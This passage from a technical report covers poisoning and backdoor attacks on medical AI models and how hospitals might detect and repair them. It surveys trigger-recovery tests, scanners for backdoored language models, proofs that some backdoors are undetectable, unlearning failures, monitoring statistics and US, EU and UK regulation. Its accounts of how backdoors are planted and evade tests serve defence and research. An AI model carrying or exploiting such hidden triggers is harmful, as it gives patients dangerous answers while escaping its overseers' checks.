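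The same limit applies to an attacker's records, but it weakens quickly as their number grows. For $m$ records and a budget of $b$, the factor is $e^{mb}$. With a budget of 1, a single record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but the limit for ten records is about 22,000 times, which is too high to give real protection. A much smaller budget would give useful protection against ten records, but it needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

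There is little medical evidence on using differential privacy to defend against poisoning. The defence tests reviewed in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) mostly concern attackers who try to identify patients or reconstruct their data. Local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise before sharing any data, can even help an attacker who is poisoning the data. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites several studies in which a small share of dishonest participants distorted the results.

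Penalising large parameters, a standard part of training, also reduces the effect of single records. But Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, because a less flexible model can't fit a few poisoned records separately from the rest. The distortion then spreads to other cases.

### Rare patients who look like poison

Even a good screen flags many genuine records. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 scans, 250 of them poisoned, with a program that finds 98% of poisoned scans and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 245 poisoned scans and 1,995 genuine ones. Losing 2% of the genuine scans at random would hardly matter, but a screen for unusual records tends to flag scans from unusual patients.

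*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIc, a method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) that repeatedly removes examples during training if their gradients are unlike those of any others. The datasets were photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, in which some combinations, such as water birds on land or blond men, are rare. EPIc removed most of the poisoned images and about the same proportion of images from the rarest group, but far fewer from the common groups.

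They compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove rare images. In the four experiments, accuracy in the worst-served group was 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points lower with ordinary EPIc. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since there were only three runs of each. The largest difference, on the faces, is much clearer. Accuracy in that group fell from 54.8% to 40.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at 94%.

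Conversely, methods that try to help small groups can make poisoning more effective. One such method trains a model, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong in a second round of training. In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, this also gave more weight to the poisoned images and raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 97.7%.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model fits some mislabelled examples worse than it fits any genuine group. Methods that give extra weight to poorly fitted examples would therefore give these mislabelled examples more weight than the genuine groups. The same result could help screening, because a program that removes the worst-fitted examples first would reach those poisoned ones before the rare patients. But the hospital doesn't know how many poisoned examples there are, so it wouldn't know when to stop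 removing them.

Having a person review flagged records avoids deleting them automatically. *Machine learning detection of small Strombolian eruptions in noisy multitemporal infrared images*, a study of volcano monitoring, ran a label screen five times on 54,071 images. People first checked the images that all five runs had flagged, then those flagged by four and by three. They relabelled 1,288 images and kept the ones that were merely difficult. At the hospital above, a radiologist would need about 75 hours to review all 2,240 flagged scans at two minutes each. Before deleting any records, the hospital can also count the flagged scans from each patient group, which takes minutes if the data still includes age, sex and diagnosis.

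## Testing a trained model for poisoning and repairing it

A hospital that buys or downloads a model rarely gets the training data, so it usually has to test the finished model for poisoning instead of screening the data.

### Why a standard test set misses a backdoor

Ordinary test cases don't contain a trigger that an attacker invented, so testing with more of them won't reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. On an image of just 28 by 28 pixels, a black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels can have 65,536 patterns in 625 positions, or about 41 million combinations, and a tester wouldn't know the patch's size or shape.

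Most tests therefore look for a trigger's side effects. An attacker usually wants a trigger that is small, works on almost any input and overrides everything else in that input, and a tester can measure the effects of these properties.

### Neural Cleanse

To make a clean network put every image in the same class, a tester has to alter a large part of each image. In a backdoored network, a small mark is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a test. For each class $t$, their program searches for the smallest pattern that pushes all images into that class:

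$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t,\; f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

$\Delta$ holds the pattern's colours. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it). The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the altered images to class $t$. The second term adds up the mask's values to penalise large patterns, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

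The search produces one pattern size $s_t$ per class, and the program then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\lvert s_t - \operatorname{median}(s) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. For example, if the median pattern covers 64 pixels, one class's pattern covers 16 and the denominator is 13, that class has an index of 3.7.

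Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks stayed below 2. In two of the face networks, the program also flagged classes that had no backdoor, 23 in one network and 1 in the other. The recovered pattern was usually in the same place as the real trigger. In two networks that attackers had built by a different method, it was elsewhere and six to eleven times smaller than the real trigger. A tester can therefore find a working trigger that isn't the attacker's.

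The test needs the model file and a set of correctly labelled clean cases. It assumes that most classes have no backdoor and that the trigger is small. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as limited against large triggers. For the same reason, the test would probably miss a trigger spread over the whole image, like the hidden frequency triggers in the earlier skin lesion experiment.

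The index has a more basic problem with the many clinical models that have only two classes. The median of two pattern sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and can never reach 2. A hospital testing a yes-or-no pneumonia detector would instead have to compare the pattern sizes with those of a clean model for the same task, if the hospital had one.

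### STRIP

Gao and colleagues test each input as it arrives instead of testing the model in advance. Their program blends the new image with many others from a clean set and gives the blends to the model. Blending should make a clean image hard to classify, but if the image contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer with confidence. The program measures this with entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_{n,c} \log_2 p_{n,c}$$

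Here $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for blend $n$. $H$ is zero if the model gives all the probability to one class for every blend, and 3.3 if it always spreads the probability evenly over ten classes. The program flags an input if $H$ falls below a threshold.

In one example, 600 of 50,000 training images of digits carried a small square and the label 7. The model's predictions varied widely when the researchers blended a clean 8 with other digits, but they were always 7 when the 8 carried the square. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, the test missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall.

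STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities and some clean cases, so it can test a model that a vendor runs on its own servers. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends it beyond images. But STRIP relies on the trigger working on any input. If the trigger works only in patients over 80, blending in scans of younger patients might switch the trigger off, and STRIP would miss it.

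Medical images are also harder to test this way than digits. A blend of two healthy chest X-rays still looks healthy, so the model may be confident about every blend of a clean image. Blending only with X-rays that show pneumonia might help, but Gao and colleagues' main experiments used digits, traffic signs and ordinary photographs. False alarms would be a burden too, since at a rate of 1%, a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would get about 1,000 of them even without an attack.

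### Removing words from medical text

For text, software can remove words instead of blending inputs. ONION, a method from 2020, deletes each word in turn and checks whether the rest reads more naturally, since a planted word often disrupts its sentence. It needs only the text and a general language model, but it misses triggers that fit naturally in the sentence.

Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, designed three attacks with such triggers:

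- **Mental health.** In 4,554 texts sorted into six categories, the name of an invented app makes the model call people with a social media addiction healthy.
- **Diagnosis.** In descriptions of 22 conditions, an ordinary symptom word pushes the answer towards high blood pressure.
- **Referral.** In about 10,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, words about eyesight make a chatbot recommend a particular clinic.

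Their defence measures how much each word $w$ contributes to the attacker's chosen label $c$:

$$S(w, x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus w)$$

Here $f_c$ is the model's score for label $c$, and $x \setminus w$ is the text without the word. SCOUT trains a temporary model, averages $S$ over all the training texts that contain the word and have label $c$, and flags the words with the highest averages. It then deletes every text with label $c$ that contains a flagged word, and the developer trains the final model on the remaining texts. This adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

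Afane and colleagues compared SCOUT with four other defences: ONION, STRIP, MDP and BTU. MDP hides words and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. BTU looks for words whose stored values changed abnormally during training. The table gives results for three small language models, averaged over poisoning rates of 5%, 8% and 10%.

| Task | Model | Attack success, no defence | With SCOUT | With best rival | Accuracy before / after SCOUT |
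|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | DistilBERT | 100% | 44% | 46% (MDP) | 92.3% / 90.2% |
| Mental health | RoBERTa-tiny | 95% | 29% | 31% (MDP) | 89.7% / 88.6% |
| Mental health | MobileBERT | 100% | 25% | 22% (MDP) | 91.8% / 92.1% |
| Diagnosis | DistilBERT | 94% | 31% | 37% (BTU) | 78.8% / 93.9% |
| Diagnosis | RoBERTa-tiny | 69% | 28% | 25% (BTU) | 88.4% / 86.2% |
| Diagnosis | MobileBERT | 96% | 25% | 42% (BTU) | 80.6% / 79.5% |

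In the referral test, SCOUT lowered the attack success rate in seven small chatbots. The rates ranged from 31% to 100% before SCOUT was applied and from 0% to 52% afterward. MDP did slightly better than SCOUT on one chatbot, and ONION matched SCOUT's 0% on another. Across all 13 combinations of task and model, SCOUT did best in nine, tied in one, and did worse than another method in three.

Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The jump from 78.8% to 93.9% looks like an error, because every other defence lowered that model's accuracy. More seriously, at least a quarter of the triggered inputs still got the attacker's answer in the two classification tasks. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how often a clean model makes them.

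SCOUT also flags the highest-scoring words whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. In medical text, the words that point most strongly to a diagnosis often name its real symptoms, so the program may delete some of the most useful examples. A hospital that buys a finished model can't run SCOUT, because it filters training data.

### Recovering triggers from language models

A language model can write almost anything, so a tester can't search for a pattern for each class. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way around this at Microsoft. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the model itself can supply candidate triggers. Their scanner works in four steps:

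1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. It often writes out training examples, including poisoned ones with the trigger.
2. Collect strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers drastically.

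The score in step 3 is an average over the test questions of

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures how much the model uses the candidate string when it processes the question, which is little for a trigger because the model handles it almost separately. The second is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model has one fixed answer. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

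The researchers tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor.

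Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's main limits. It needs the model file, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and hasn't been tested on models that also read images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

The scanner searches for triggers without information about what the backdoor does, but step 4 requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. To find a medical backdoor, a hospital would also need a measure of harmful medical advice, perhaps something like the knowledge-graph check, which raises many false alarms.

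The scanner also fails if the model doesn't leak its poisoned examples. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) doesn't need them, because it trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. As *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains, the remaining differences between the two models are concentrated on the hidden behaviour, and they also appear on prompts that only resemble the trigger. In two tests on models that other researchers had backdoored, the method found the right kind of prompt without setting off the backdoor. It requires a suitable clean model to train.

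Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic built simple detectors that predicted when its own deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. But such a detector can only respond once someone uses the trigger, and it has to measure the right signal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French, but detectors that read the language from the model's middle and later layers still classified the text as English.

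### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these tests depend on the attacker leaving a trace. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains the model can insert a backdoor without leaving a trace.

Their first construction, which works for any classifier, has the attacker add a digital signature check to the model. If an input's least noticeable details, such as the last digits of some measurements, form a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it answers normally. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program without the attacker's secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to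 reverse.

Someone who inspects the model file might notice the signature check. The second construction survives even that, but the proof covers only certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves alone. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker picks the $g_i$ so that adding a secret key to $x$ shifts every $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by about one half, not counting whole numbers. Shifting by one half reverses the sign of each cosine, so the whole sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer. Telling these $g_i$ from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption methods rely.

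This attacker uses the genuine training data and the correct algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A hospital could therefore inspect every training record of a purchased model and find nothing wrong, even though the model has a backdoor.

The proofs don't apply to an insider who can only alter records, because both constructions require control over the model or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without proving it, that methods such as spectral signatures could probably detect a backdoor planted through data poisoning. In experiments, however, spectral signatures have missed subtler poisoned images. The theorem rules out a universal test for purchased models but doesn't establish how well tests can detect poisoned data.

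Two proposed defences don't depend on finding the backdoor. One averages the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes to the input, but too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. The other requires the vendor to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure with fairly chosen random numbers. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and is harder to apply when the client also relies on the vendor to design the training.

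### Pruning and further training

Pruning switches off the parts of a network that a backdoor uses. In the networks that Wang and colleagues examined, the 1% of units in a late layer that responded most to the trigger were enough to make the backdoor work. A tester who has recovered a trigger can use it to look for those units. Fine-Pruning doesn't need the trigger. It removes units that contribute little on clean cases, but accuracy fell rapidly when Wang and colleagues tried it on a traffic sign network. In a medical model, some of the units that seem unnecessary on ordinary cases might recognise rare diseases.

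Finding the units that respond to a trigger may not be enough to repair a language model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it.

Further training on clean data is simpler, but backdoors often fade slowly unless the new examples address the planted behaviour. A dishonest supplier can also make this training useless. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same answers but gradient descent no longer changes it.

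### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model that judged film reviews. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

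The simplest method, further training on the remaining clean data, worked fairly well against indiscriminate poisoning, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% when 1,250 of 50,000 images were poisoned. It usually failed against targeted poisoning, even though overall accuracy looked good. Other methods did more harm than the attack. Retraining only the last layers lowered accuracy to 43.3%, and reversing the training steps for the poisoned images reduced it to chance. Some methods worked on images but not on text.

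Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a sensitive check for leftover traces. They added random noise $\xi$ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\epsilon\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

for each of these images, where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the noise and $g$ shows how the model's loss changes when the original image changes slightly. If the model retains nothing of the noise, $I$ averages zero. It stayed above zero for models that a standard privacy test had suggested were clean.

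They offer two explanations for the failures, and checked both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect. The pneumonia detector with a hidden mark is an extreme case, because clean X-rays never change the parameter $v$ that responds to the mark.

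A hospital would rarely have a complete list of poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that when 1% of the training set was poisoned, even full retraining did poorly if researchers had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data. In a set of 50,000 records, at least 100 poisoned ones would remain, which can be enough to plant the backdoor again.

One method, SSD, can do better than retraining in this situation by weakening the parameters that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. But it did not help when the poisoning swapped labels between two classes, which is closer to a false diagnosis. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved SSD's removal of backdoors and cut the average loss of accuracy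 from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points.

More recent work hasn't produced a reliable general method. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its settings, even when all the poisoned data had been identified. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can still be told apart from retrained ones even when all the data was clean.

Retraining a risk score or a small image classifier takes little computation, so a hospital has little reason to use unlearning instead. If it can't identify all the bad records, it can retrain without any data from the suspect source or period, though this also discards genuine cases. Almost no hospital can retrain a large language model from scratch, so a hospital using one would have to go back to an earlier version or replace the model.

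### What a hospital that only buys a model can do

The buyer's options depend on what the vendor provides:

| Test or repair | What the hospital needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output probabilities, clean cases | Triggers that work only on some inputs |
| ONION | Incoming text | Triggers that fit the context |
| Neural Cleanse | Model file, clean cases | Large triggers, models with two classes |
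| Microsoft's scanner | Model file | Variable triggers and open-ended answers |
| Pruning or further training | Model file, clean cases | May leave the backdoor or lower accuracy |
| SCOUT | Training data | Many triggered inputs still work |
| Unlearning or retraining | Training data, list of bad records | Poisoned records missing from the list |

A hospital that reaches the model only through the vendor's servers can use only the methods in the first two rows. With the model file, it can also use the next three or hire a specialist to do so. If the vendor won't release the file, the hospital can ask for an independent laboratory to test the model. It can also require the vendor by contract to keep the training data and earlier versions, which are needed to retrain the model or go back to a clean one.

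A hospital that can see only the model's answers can still check whether marks on its own images affect them. Staff could cover the printed letters and the area outside the body on a few hundred X-rays and compare the answers before and after. If many answers change, the model relies on something other than the patient's anatomy. The check would also reveal accidental shortcuts, but not a trigger absent from the hospital's images.

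None of the trigger tests would detect label flipping against a patient group, because that attack has no trigger. A hospital buying the model is better placed to detect it than the developer, because the hospital's own patients weren't in the contaminated dataset. Suppose a vendor says its cancer detector has a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital tries it on 20 confirmed cancers from one group. If the vendor's figure holds for that group, the model will find 13 or fewer of them only about once in 400 such tests. If poisoning has cut the sensitivity to 50%, it will find 13 or fewer about 94% of the time.

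## Monitoring in clinical use and what regulators require

Once a model is in use, a hospital can compare its answers with patients' eventual diagnoses, with the answers of earlier versions, and with those of doctors or other models. These comparisons can expose an attack that targets a patient group, but they are much less useful against a backdoor.

### Results by patient group and site

The main obstacle to monitoring small groups is the number of cases. Suppose a screening model normally finds 90% of the cancers in a group, and a poisoned update cuts that to 70%. The number of confirmed cancers a hospital needs to notice the fall is about

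$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is 0.9 and $p_1$ is 0.7. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for falls. Setting $z_\beta$ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The result is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.458}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 19.3$$

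or 20 cancers after rounding up. The hospital would raise the alarm if the model missed five or more of them. The formula relies on a normal approximation, and an exact calculation puts the chance of noticing the fall slightly lower, at 76%.

If 0.5% of the people screened have cancer, the hospital has to screen about 4,000 people from the group to include 20 with cancer. If the group makes up 5% of patients, that means screening 80,000 people in total, which takes two years at 40,000 a year. Checking a scanner or clinic that handles 5% of patients takes just as long. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, requires 69 cancers and almost seven years.

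Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 separate groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per group keeps the overall chance below 5%, but each group then needs 38 cancers, or 152,000 people screened.

The hospital also has to wait for the outcomes. A biopsy usually confirms a cancer the model flags within weeks, but a cancer it misses may be found only when the patient develops symptoms or returns for the next screening, perhaps two years later. Soon after an update, the hospital therefore knows about most of the cancers the model found and very few of those it missed, which makes sensitivity look too high. With two years of screening and two of follow-up, the poisoned model could be in use for four years before the figures are complete.

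The share of patients the model flags is available the same day, but it is a poor measure of missed cancers. If specificity is 95%, the fall in sensitivity lowers the share flagged in the group only from 5.43% to 5.33%, because most flags are false alarms. Detecting a change that small would take about 315,000 people from the group, almost 80 times as many as counting confirmed cancers would.

Alternatively, a radiologist could reread every scan that the model cleared. For 4,000 people, this would take about 125 hours at two minutes a scan and would find most of the missed cancers without the wait.

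### Comparing each version with earlier ones

Retraining can introduce poisoned data, so the hospital or vendor should test each new version before using it. The best test uses a fixed set of confirmed cases, drawn from every patient group and never used for training. A small set can be enough because the outcomes are already known and both versions read the same scans. Suppose the old version finds five cancers that the new one misses, and the new one finds none that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of those five scans would be equally likely to favour either, and the probability of all five favouring the old version would be 1 in 32.

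Timing helps distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift, such as a change in patients or equipment. If results on the fixed set of scans change after an update, the cause can't be a change in patients or scanners. The parameters of most clinical models stay the same between updates, so new poisoned data can't explain a gradual decline.

An attacker could still spread the damage over many updates. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the current version of a radiology model with the two before it. If sensitivity in a group fell by two percentage points per update, that comparison would never show a gap of more than four points, even after ten updates had lowered sensitivity by 20. Adding the first approved version to the comparison would reveal the whole decline, unless that version was already poisoned.

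### Disagreement between models and with doctors

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) proposes showing doctors where several AI models disagree. MEDLEY stands for Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity, and it works in three stages:

1. Several different models assess the same case in parallel.
2. The system compares and organises their answers without forcing a consensus.
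3. The doctor sees the majority and minority answers and which model gave each.

In a proof of concept with synthetic cases, the language models proposed an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case. For one kidney disease, they proposed 58 alternatives, some implausible. The test showed that running many models together was feasible, but it did not show that their disagreements could reveal poisoning.

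Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY for that purpose. A hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree. Staff would then look for a sudden rise in disagreement in one patient group, a cluster of disagreements in time that ordinary drift doesn't explain, or disagreements concentrated on one type of decision. For organ allocation, MEDLEY would compare a machine-learning model, an established liver disease score and clinical judgment. They describe all these arrangements as theoretical and "unvalidated", and leave the computing cost, the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate to future research.

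A rough calculation suggests that counting disagreements between models would work poorly for rare diseases. Abtahi and colleagues say that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If two models disagree on 4%, the group of 4,000 people above would produce about 160 disagreements, give or take 12 by chance. The fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would add at most four. For a condition that affects 20% of the group, the same fall could add 160, doubling the total.

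Disagreements may be more useful for choosing which scans to reread. A radiologist could review 164 scans in about five and a half hours and might find the four additional missed cancers without waiting years for symptoms to appear.

All of this depends on the second model not being poisoned too. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share the same weakness. Different data probably matters most, because when Kulkarni and colleagues flipped training labels, it made results worse for young patients in all three network designs they tested. Models from different vendors could share poisoned examples if they were trained on the same public dataset.

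If different models agree with one another but differ from their older versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of a legitimate change. This rule is risky because several vendors adding the same poisoned dataset would produce the same pattern.

The model's answers can also be compared with doctors' own readings, which don't depend on a second model's training data. The comparison is most informative if doctors record their diagnosis before they see the model's answer, which might otherwise influence them. A doctor may also catch a single error caused by a backdoor, but one case is unlikely to reveal the cause.

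Abtahi and colleagues also recommend models whose outputs staff can check against known limits. Dynasmile, a system that analyses videos of smiles for orthodontists, reduces each video to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would stand out. But an attacker can stay within the limits, for example by making a model recommend a warfarin dose that is twice what one patient needs but may be normal for another.

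### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mentions data poisoning in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025. The draft is labeled "Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA defines data poisoning in the draft as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data.

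Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* explains that the FDA wants applications for "cyber devices" to address the risk of data poisoning. These are, roughly, devices with software that can connect to the internet. Data poisoning appears in a list of AI risks that also includes model theft, data leakage, and unintentional problems such as bias and performance drift.

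The FDA had still not published a final version of the guidance in late October 2026, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include AI.

The draft may already affect applications. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products that don't connect to the internet. The law firm advises manufacturers, so it has some interest in stressing the burden, but it also sees the agency's questions first-hand.

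The binding rule, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, requires makers of cyber devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and to list the device's software components. A training dataset isn't a software component, so a poisoned one wouldn't appear on that list. The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, which the AI draft supplements, explains what security information to submit, but it is also nonbinding.

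The FDA's final guidance on planned updates is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA authorises a plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new marketing application for each one. Poisoned data could therefore enter through a retraining that the FDA doesn't review separately. However, the plan must describe how the manufacturer will test each update, so before authorising it, the FDA could ask for those tests to compare the update with earlier versions in every patient group.

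Rules for generative AI devices are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law and mentions data poisoning, but the relevant articles don't yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of training data and check it for harmful bias. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but a developer who had to document where data came from would have found it very hard to use the Kaggle stroke dataset.

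*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, explicitly requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An AI scribe that retrains on its own notes could create such a loop.

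Article 15 is less clear about insiders. Its general security duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously describe a technician who alters records with a valid login. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers insiders too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that deliberate attacks and other factors can cause unintended changes in a model's output. Article 15 addresses errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, so a manufacturer has duties in both cases, even if nobody can tell which occurred.

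The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* says the vast majority of these devices meet that condition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If regulators count retraining as a significant design change, an older device that is later retrained would come under the rules.

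Articles 10 and 15 could also be weakened before then. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas. The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls it regrettable that medical devices were not treated the same way. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

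Manufacturers also lack technical standards for showing that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard, on quality management. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right that the Act sets no specific tests for resistance to attack in medical devices, although it requires measures against poisoning.

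### Britain and the joint security guidance

British device law dates from 2002 and doesn't mention data poisoning. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The government's code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, mentions data poisoning, but the code is voluntary.

New rules for generative AI are still in preparation. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators discussed their efforts at a conference in October 2026. (The MHRA is Britain's medicines and devices regulator.)

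Britain also co-signed the May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security, the source of the earlier advice on signatures and change logs. The guidance lists poisoned data and drift as separate risks. It applies to AI in general and is only advisory.

| Text | Names data poisoning? | What it asks for | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Yes | Information on data, validation, security risks and monitoring | No |
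| Section 524B (US) | No | Plan for security weaknesses, list of software | Yes, for cyber devices |
| FDA general cybersecurity guidance | Covers device security in general | Security information in applications | No |
| FDA guidance on planned updates | Covers updates, not attacks | Planned changes and how to test them | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | No | Data origin, labelling, bias checks | Not yet for medical devices |
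| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Measures against poisoning, declared accuracy | Not yet for medical devices |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Yes | Signed data, logs of changes | No |
| UK code of practice | Yes | Security measures, records of data sources | No |
| UK device law | No | Monitoring after sale, incident reports | Yes |

### Do privacy laws hide attacks?

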